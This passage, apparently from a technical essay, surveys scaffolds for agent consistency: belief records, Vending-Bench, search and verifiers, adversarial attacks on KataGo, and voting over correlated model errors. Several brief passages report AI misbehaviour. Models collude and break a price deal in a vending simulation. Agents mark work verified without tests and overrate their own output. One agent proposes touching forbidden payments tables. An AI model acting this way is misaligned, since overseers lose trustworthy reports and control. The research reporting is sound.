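P is the share of the items open at the start of the period that stayed open throughout. S is the share of steps that made no progress. R measures how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier condition. The scaffold calculates the score separately for things to find out and things to achieve, and keeps the lower one. Suppose the valve buyer's only open item is whether supplier B can deliver by 1 November. After five steps it is still open, so P is 1. Four of the five steps made no progress, so S is 0.8. R is 0.5. The health score is 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. If that is at or below a set threshold, the scaffold adds an instruction to the next prompt. The instruction might tell an agent that keeps emailing the same supplier to stop and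 find a new source of information.

Luo and colleagues compared this design with the raw history and four other ways of managing context, using three models and four benchmarks (household tasks in a text simulation, long tool-use tasks, computer-service faults and medical diagnosis). Their design had the best overall score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen3.7-Plus, it correctly diagnosed 40 of 103 computer faults, compared with 25 for the raw history and 29 for the next-best method. The gains were smaller where the model was already strong, as with GLM-5.3, which went from 93.3% to 97.0% on the household tasks.

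The results on LOCA-Bench, the tool-use tasks, show how much the checker mattered:

| Model | Raw history (%) | Belief record, no checker (%) | Belief record with checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6 | 44.6 | 56.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 70.9 |

Without the checker, the written record was no better than the plain history. On the other three benchmarks, the unchecked record beat the plain history, and on medical diagnosis the checker added less than one percentage point. Luo and colleagues suggest that checking matters most when the agent has to reconcile a changing world with its earlier notes. As the environment descriptions on LOCA-Bench grew from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, their design's performance stayed roughly level, and at the largest size it led the strongest rival by 10.7 to 16 points.

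On the computer faults, the design used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as with the raw history. A fairer comparison would use the same number of tokens to run the plain agent five times and combine the answers. The checker was also the same model as the agent, so it can share the agent's mistakes. For work with good tests, such as the late-delivery feature, a list of items with statuses is probably enough. A belief record is more useful when the job is to find something out.

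### Vending-Bench

In 2025, Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs used Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, to test how well agents use notes and databases. The agent had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and none of these tasks was hard on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so lack of space does not explain them. The agents could save information but didn't keep it accurate or use it at the right time.

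The successor to Vending-Bench is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, scored as an average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent starts with $500, can write notes and set reminders, and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The scaffold trims the context at 69,000 tokens, so the agent's only record of most of the year is what it wrote down.

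Agents now finish the year with a profit. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a version of the simulation in which three models ran competing machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year with a single machine, but competition lowers prices, so that figure is only a rough guide.

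The balance measures business skill as well as goal consistency, so an agent that remembers everything but negotiates badly will score poorly. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. This broke the agreement but may still have served the goal of making money. A tester has to compare an agent's notes with its actions to find out whether it lost track of what it was doing.

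### How a stored record fails

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, and had an AI judge classify the failures. Memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions accounted for 27.5%. The rest came from planning errors, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and early errors that grew. People checked the judge's classifications on only 40 runs, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that better storage alone would not prevent most failures.

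The record can be out of date. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that kept writing database queries with old column names after someone had changed the database. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, found that many memory systems have little or no maintenance, so old entries accumulate. If new sessions arrive faster than the system can process the old ones, it must either make them wait or give them outdated memory. Repeated "not found" errors are a typical sign of an outdated record. The scaffold can date each entry and check the real world again before any step that is hard to undo.

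An item can also be marked complete when it isn't. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a command failed without an error message, and the agent treated it as successful and built later steps on it. Asking the agent to grade itself is a poor safeguard, since Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work. The tester should look for items marked "verified" with no test result in the log, and rerun a random sample of finished items. A safer design lets only the scaffold mark items "verified", after running the tests itself.

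Shortening an agent's history can remove too much information. In Luo and colleagues' tests on LOCA-Bench, PACE, a method that keeps more or less detail depending on its predicted relevance, scored 25 to 28 points below the raw history. Summaries also lose constraints. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given constraint, the chance that it survives ten summaries is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The scaffold should therefore copy constraints word for word from the file instead of summarizing them. Searching the saved prompts will show whether a constraint dropped out, but not whether the model followed it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told never to touch the payments tables but later proposed deleting an index on them, although the order was still in its history. Constraints can also be lost when one agent hands work to another.

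The hardest failure to notice is a mistake in the saved goal. If the manager types 5,000 valves when the factory needs 500, every session reloads the mistake. The completion test also checks for 5,000, so the work passes and the log looks normal. Checks against the file can't catch this, so someone has to compare the file with an independent source, such as the factory's original request, before work begins. This matters even more when a model writes the goal. Anthropic's planning agent turned a one-sentence request for a game maker into a specification with 16 features, including sound effects and an AI level designer that the user had not mentioned. The other agents then built and tested to that specification.

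## Putting search or a planner around an inconsistent evaluator

A system that keeps its goal in a file still has to compare possible next steps. If it uses a model to do this and the model's scores shift with wording or chance, the system's choices shift too. Game programs face the same problem because their evaluator, the function that scores a position, is often wrong. They therefore look several moves ahead, score many positions and combine the scores into one choice.

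The classic way to combine search with an evaluator is minimax. The program works out every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and uses the evaluator to score the final positions, called leaves. It then works backwards, taking the highest score where it is the program's turn and the lowest where it is the opponent's. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move X, leading to positions scored 0.9 and 0.2, and two replies to move Y, leading to 0.5 and 0.6. The opponent will choose the reply with the lower score, so X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.5, and the program plays Y.

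### Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, the number of sequences grows too fast for plain minimax. Monte Carlo tree search examines only part of the tree, and concentrates on moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the most common version as a loop:

1. Selection. Start from the current position and follow the move with the highest selection score, again and again, until you reach a position that is not yet in the tree.
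2. Evaluation. Estimate the value of the new position with random play to the end of the game, a hand-written rule or a neural network. If the game is over, use the actual result. Add the position to the tree.
3. Backpropagation. Include the result in the running average of every position on the path, and raise their visit counts by one.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average. The selection score of a move is

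Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant that the developer sets. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It tried move X 80 times, with an average of 0.6, and move Y 20 times, with an average of 0.5. If c is 0.5, X scores 0.72 and Y scores 0.74, so the search looks at Y next. If c is 0.1, X scores 0.62 and Y 0.55, and the search stays with X. A low c risks missing a good move that started badly, while a high c spreads the effort thinly.

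DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combined this search with a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the network as taking a position and returning the expected result and a probability for each move. Programs of this type use a variant of the selection score that gives a larger exploration bonus to moves to which the network assigns a higher probability. The network then trains on the search results and learns to predict the move the search would choose, so the model takes over some of the scaffold's work.

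AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

### Chess positions that should get the same score

The rules of chess imply that some pairs of positions must have the same value, even though the true value of most positions is unknown. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used four kinds of pairs to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built like AlphaZero. They created the pairs by rotating or reflecting boards that had no pawns or castling rights, swapping the two sides' pieces, playing the only legal move, or playing the program's own recommended move. Leela's scores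 run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

With 400 positions searched per evaluation, Leela was nearly always consistent. The scores differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of the rotated or reflected boards and 0.01% of the swapped ones. But a few failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after Black played it.

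The researchers repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than a given amount.

| Positions searched | More than 0.1 (%) | More than 0.25 (%) | More than 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lookahead) | 32.9 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 3,200 | 0.5 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |

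The network was the same in every row, so the improvement came from the search. This is unusually direct evidence that a scaffold can make a system more consistent than its model. The check somewhat favours search, because the first evaluation has already explored part of the tree that the second one explores. Returns also diminish, since an eightfold increase from 400 positions to 3,200 cut failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

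Those rates apply to positions that nobody selected to expose inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues searched for boards that Leela scored inconsistently, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines the worst cases. They found up to nine times as many large failures as with random boards. A supplier who can experiment with the wording of his offers can search for a purchasing system's inconsistencies in the same way.

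Language models evaluate chess positions far less consistently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. The best model's two scores were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often declared the rotated position illegal. Search can still make such a model useful, and Hu and colleagues cite work in which a language model with search reached grandmaster level.

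When a developer knows which changes to the input shouldn't affect the evaluation, averaging over them takes less computation than searching deeper. KataGo, a Go program, averages its move probabilities over rotations and reflections of the board by default. A purchasing system could likewise score each pair of suppliers in both orders and average the results.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

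Deeper search usually improves play, but in the early 1980s Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which it made minimax's decisions worse. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

Suppose every position is either a win or a loss for the program, and the evaluator mislabels each leaf with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The program is to move at a parent position with two children. The parent is a win if at least one child is a win, and the program labels it a win if it labels at least one child a win.

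| True state of the children | What makes the program misread the parent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both losing | It misreads at least one child | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| One winning | It misreads the winning child and reads the losing one correctly | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Both winning | It misreads both | 0.1² = 0.01 |

Looking one move ahead nearly doubles the error in the top row and nearly eliminates it in the bottom row. The effect grows over several levels as the players take turns. If the player to move in a winning position always has exactly one winning move, the chance of misjudging the top position rises from 10% without lookahead to about 17% with two levels and 27% with four. If both moves always win, that chance falls below 4% with two levels and to about 0.5% or less with four.

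Real games are mostly forgiving. For example, a chess player who is a queen ahead can win with many different moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan summarize a 2010 analysis by Nau and others, which found that pathology is worst when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator has only a few distinct scores. Pathology is not widespread in real games, although it occurs in some sub-games of chess.

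Nguyen and Ramanujan then asked whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same weakness. They generated artificial games with a setting called the critical rate. At a rate of 1, every winning position has a single winning move, and at 0 no move is a mistake. They ran the search on 500 games per setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 rounds. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a high c, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. The estimated rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, but they did not show that more search leads to worse decisions in chess.

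They also proved that, at a critical rate of 1, the problem occurs even with a perfect evaluator if c is large enough. The search then visits all moves about equally, so a move's average reflects the share of winning positions beneath it. Suppose each position has two moves. One level below the right move, all positions are wins, compared with half of those below the wrong move. Three levels down, the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and five levels down they are 69% and 66%. The two averages therefore become harder to tell apart as the tree gets deeper.

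A builder can detect this by running the planner on tasks with known answers at several search budgets and plotting its accuracy at each. If accuracy falls at larger budgets, the planner should stop at the budget where it peaked or use a lower c.

### Errors that search does not remove

Search works best when the evaluator's mistakes are scattered, but KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a systematic one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights.

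"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" first describes an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule that forbade KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

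The researchers trained a second attacker against this patched version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% with 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one round of the search. Against the original KataGo with ten million visits per move, it still won 72% of 50 games, although that much search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Human amateurs can beat this attacker. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

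KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but the network misjudged the ring in position after position, so the average was also wrong. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about later attacks, suggests another possible reason, which is that the network rates the crucial moves so low that the search rarely reaches the capture. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but not enough to make the program safe.

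KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new ones. They also tried two other defences. In the first, they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it, repeating this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced the network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table shows how new attackers did when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

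| Defence | Games won by a new attacker (%) |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 78 |

All three attackers used variations of the ring that look much alike to a human player. Training on ring positions and the nine rounds of attack and defence both worked well against attacks the program had already faced. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore such positions. They think a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness, but in the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

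The rule against early passing worked because the researchers could state the mistake exactly and correct it in ordinary code. Planners built around language models apply the same idea more broadly.

### A language model proposes, a verifier checks

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models cannot reliably plan or check plans, but are good at suggesting them. In their tests, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of a set of block-stacking problems, and none after the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. GPT-4 did worse on map-colouring puzzles when it checked its own answers than when it kept its first answer, because it rejected correct solutions. Those models date from early 2024 or before, so the scores are no guide to what current models can do, but the design the researchers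 proposed does not depend on them.

In that design, which they call LLM-Modulo, the model proposes plans and a set of critics tests them. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built it as follows:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt with the task, the constraints, the required format and one or more examples.
2. The model proposes a plan.
3. A format critic checks that software can read the plan.
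4. Constraint critics check it against the rules of the task.
5. If any critic objects, a controller combines the objections into one message and sends it to the model with the original prompt and the failed plan.
6. The loop ends when every critic approves or after ten attempts. In the latter case, the system returns no plan.

Suppose the valve buyer needs 500 valves by 1 November for at most 40,000. The model first proposes supplier B, and the date critic flags that B delivers on 6 November. The model then proposes supplier A for 41,500, and the price critic rejects that plan. Finally, the model proposes buying 300 from A and 200 from C for 39,200 in total, with both deliveries by 30 October, and this plan passes every critic.

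A verifier is sound if it never approves a bad plan. When all the critics are sound, every plan that the system returns meets the rules they check, however erratic the model is. Whether it returns a plan at all depends on the model, because the critics can only judge what the model suggests. Gundawar and colleagues measured the share of tasks solved in four kinds of scheduling:

| Task | GPT-4o alone (%) | GPT-4o with critics (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics (%) |
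|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trips between cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meetings with friends | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar appointments | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The critics helped in every case, but the system had up to ten attempts and the model alone had one. If Claude had an independent 39.4% chance of success on each attempt at every trip, it would have solved over 99% of them within ten attempts. It solved 47%, so it must have failed every attempt on many trips. GPT-4o solved 40%, compared with about 29% expected from independent retries, which suggests that the critics' objections helped it correct its plans.

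The guarantee covers only what the critics check. In the meeting task, the aim was to meet as many friends as possible, but the only constraint critic checked that each meeting was feasible. A plan to meet one friend could pass even if there was time for five. The critics for all four tasks came from the benchmarks' own grading code, and a company buying valves has no such code. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write critics from a description of the task, and after small corrections these worked as well as the originals. Without the originals for comparison, a builder would have to test such critics on plans with known faults.

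Later systems differ mainly in who supplies the rules and how strong the check is. *VeriPlan* (2025) translates a user's requirements into formal rules, lets the user adjust how strictly each applies, and runs a model checker, a program that tests whether a plan can break the rules. It was evaluated in a study with 12 users. *GNNVerifier* (2026) represents a plan as a graph and trains a neural network to find faults, using good plans that the researchers deliberately damaged. Its feedback helped models correct their plans, and it could suit tasks whose rules nobody can write down completely. But a learned verifier is another evaluator and can have blind spots, like KataGo's network.

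Proof search comes closest to having a verifier with no blind spots. A model suggests steps in a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts only those that follow from the rules of logic, so bad suggestions waste time but do no other harm. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) applies this to planning. The model writes a program meant to solve every problem of a given type, together with a proof that it does, and Lean checks the proof. Checking individual plans cannot show that the program solves every problem, because it might fail on the next one. However, the proof covers only a formal description of the task. If the description of a warehouse omits the fact that a forklift can carry only one pallet, Lean will accept a program whose plans fail in the real warehouse.

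### A wrong objective and overrated options

A planner that gives each supplier one fixed score and picks the highest cannot have the cyclic preferences among suppliers that the money pump exploits. The cycle can return if the model instead compares each pair of suppliers separately. Combining several samples into each score reduces random variation but does not remove errors the samples share.

The planner's choices are then consistent with its objective, but the objective may be wrong. If the score counts only price and delivery date, the system will reliably buy cheap valves that fail within a year. More search makes this worse, because it finds cheaper and flimsier valves. The critics approve every order, so the fault shows up only in something they do not measure, such as how often valves are replaced.

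Selection also causes errors when the objective is right. Suppose ten suppliers would each cost 40,000, and the evaluator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1,000. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 38,460, because the planner picks the supplier whose cost was most underestimated. With 100 suppliers, the lowest will average about 37,490. Economists and statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and the error grows with the number of options a planner considers.

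Something similar appears in Chess960, a form of chess with 960 shuffled starting positions. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) follows the positions that Stockfish rated most favourable to White at search depth 10, where depth counts each player's moves separately. The top ratings had dropped to about 1.16 pawns at depth 15, and the highest was 0.81 at depth 30. The lowest-rated positions changed much less, so selection is probably not the only cause. Shallow search may also misjudge the extreme positions more.

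One remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, moving less reliable estimates further. If suppliers' real costs vary about as much as the evaluator's errors, an estimate of 38,000 against an average of 40,000 should become 39,000. When some estimates are more reliable than others, this can also change which supplier wins. Another remedy is to score the winner again with a different evaluator before the order goes out, since the same one may repeat its mistake. To measure the problem, a tester can compare predicted and actual costs for the suppliers the system chose, and for a few it rejected but the company used anyway. If costs exceed predictions only for the chosen suppliers, selection is the likely cause.

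## Combining inconsistent samples into one choice

Scoring the winning supplier a second time is a small example of a general method of asking for several answers and combining them. Developers usually ask one language model the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer, which researchers call self-consistency. It needs no evaluator or verifier, so it fits almost any product. Whether it helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

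### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions:

- there are exactly two options, one of them correct;
- every voter picks one option;
- all voters are equally likely to be right;
- each is right more than half the time;
- they err independently, with no influence from one another or from any outside factor.

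Under these conditions, a larger group (with an odd number of voters) is more likely to reach the right decision, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

| Chance that one vote is right (%) | Majority of 3 right (%) | Majority of 9 right (%) | Majority of 25 right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78 | 90 | 98 |
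| 40 | 35 | 27 | 15 |

With more than two options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority. If 40% of a model's samples give the right answer and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, the right answer will still win a vote over many samples. The assumption that samples are independent causes trouble. Although each sample is drawn separately, they all come from the same network and prompt, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

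### What averaging removes

For numerical answers, the scaffold can take the average. The earlier model whose answers alternated between 0 and 4 had a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, for a total error of 8. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n and leaves the bias alone:

error = bias² + variance / n

With four samples, the error is 4 + 4/4 = 5. With 100 samples it is 4.04 and the system is almost perfectly repeatable, but no number of samples brings the error below 4, half of its original value. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, falls from 0.5 to 0.2 with four samples and to about 0.01 with 100.

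Voting has a similar effect on choices between options. If a model picks supplier B in 60% of its samples and supplier A in 40%, a majority vote over many samples will nearly always return B, even when A is the right choice.

### How far models share their errors

Using several different models doesn't fully solve this, because their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random errors would match only a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.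 Replacing a panel's members with better models may therefore make it less diverse.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. From 174,384 votes, they estimated how strongly the voters' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means complete overlap. For repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples hardly improved on a single sample. For open models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

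If all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, adding more of them cannot push the majority's error below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is the chance that one voter is right, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is about 14%. One voter is wrong 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of voters would remove less than a third of the error.

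*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) explains such a limit with a simpler model, in which nine workers usually err independently but occasionally a shared failure affects them all. Suppose each worker is wrong 20% of the time on ordinary cases, but 90% of the time on the 5% of cases that contain something misleading, such as a price list in the wrong currency. The majority is then wrong in about 7% of all cases. Adding thousands of workers would only reduce this to 5%, the share of misleading cases.

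In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because every model had one vote and weak models could outvote stronger ones.

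*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Letting the models talk to each other first can make them even less independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) treats three agents as equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, where ρ is the correlation in whether they are right, so at a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.5 voters. Debate increased the correlation between the agents, and its most consistent effect was that they agreed more on wrong answers.

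A tester can check for correlated errors by collecting two votes per question. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If both are wrong on 8%, a third vote from the same source will add little.

### When more votes make the answer worse

Most test sets mix easy and hard questions, which can hide the harm from voting. Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right 95% of the time on half of them and 45% of the time on the rest.

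| Votes | Easy questions right (%) | Hard questions right (%) | All questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 45 | 70 |
| 3 | 99 | 43 | 71 |
| 9 | 100 | 38 | 69 |
| 25 | 100 | 31 | 65 |

As votes are added, accuracy rises because the easy questions improve quickly, then falls as the vote settles on the wrong answer to more of the hard ones. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern in language models and explained it the same way. A developer who tested only one and three votes would conclude that voting helps and might then pay for 25.

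In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples per question from two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, a 64-sample vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The share of questions that got worse includes even tiny losses, while a few questions gained more than 60 percentage points. These are weak models on a hard test, so the rates are weak evidence about a stronger product, but they do show that voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on many questions.

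Bahuguna tried to limit voting to the questions where it helps, but found no good way to identify them. One attempt took eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise moved to the full vote. This saved samples but left accuracy almost unchanged. Even on the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

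Agreement may be even less informative when a model reasons before it answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. This held for both model sizes on all five sets of questions. For the larger model on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made errors rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting gained about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning.

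Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes that seemed more confident, in 280 combinations of method, model and question set. None reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) proposes a useful way to judge any such addition, including a checker that can overrule the vote. It counts the wrong answers that the addition corrects (rescues) separately from the right answers that it spoils (regressions). A system with twelve rescues and ten regressions has the same net gain as one with two rescues and no regressions, but the first has spoiled ten correct answers.

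### A million steps without an error

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that votes on every step before it takes the next one. The paper tests it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In earlier tests that the paper cites, leading models working alone almost always failed beyond five or six discs.

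MAKER repeats the following loop for each move:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt with the current position, the previous move and the strategy.
2. The model outputs the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The scaffold discards any output that is too long or has the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.
4. The remaining outputs count as votes, and the scaffold keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes.
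5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The rule uses the lead because the lead alone determines how far to trust the result when each voter's accuracy is known. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before the vote, their majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. After an 8–6 split, the chance is only 84.5%, the same as after a unanimous vote by two advisers.

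To derive MAKER's success rate, suppose a right answer with probability p competes with one wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, and swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. This factor is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. The chance of getting one step right is therefore

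1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and, if the steps are independent, the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The table applies this to a million steps with p = 0.99.

| Required lead, k | Chance that one step goes wrong | Chance that all steps go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in about 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in about 970,000 | 36% |
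| 4 | 1 in about 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four votes takes only about four votes per step on average, and the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The method depends on small steps. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves, fewer than one sample in 20,000 would be entirely right, and matching votes would take a very long time to collect.

In the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and k = 3. The model's error rate was around one in a thousand on outputs of normal length and about 10% on those over 700 tokens. The red-flagging rule discarded any output above 750 tokens. This hardly changed the average error rate, because long outputs were rare, but together with the strict format check it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

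The hardest step took 18 votes. Some outputs overlooked the small disc on top of one peg and moved disc 13 onto that peg, which the rules forbid. In the samples that Meyerson and colleagues published, two outputs made this same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the scaffold counted them as separate candidates and the votes against the right answer were split. A few lines of code that checked whether moves were legal would have rejected both outputs.

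### What the designers of MAKER supplied

The designers divided the task into single moves, decided what information each call would contain and gave the model a complete strategy, so it did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. The strategy was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. A short program can follow this rule without any model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted to test the execution of a plan separately from the insight needed to find it.

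*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applies voting to another task with a known procedure, calculating an MD5 checksum (a short code that identifies a file) through 196 dependent tool calls. Separate model calls did the arithmetic, with three samples per operation, and were mostly right. When they were wrong, they had typically found the correct sum but then subtracted the wrong multiple of a large number. Voting removes such a mistake only if it is less common than the correct answer.

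Meyerson and colleagues also tried a system in which models split up the task themselves and vote on how to split it. At the largest settings of k they tried, it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% success. This is a step towards less designer input, but multiplication breaks naturally into parts and has one right answer. Tasks such as choosing a supplier or writing a contract may not divide so easily.

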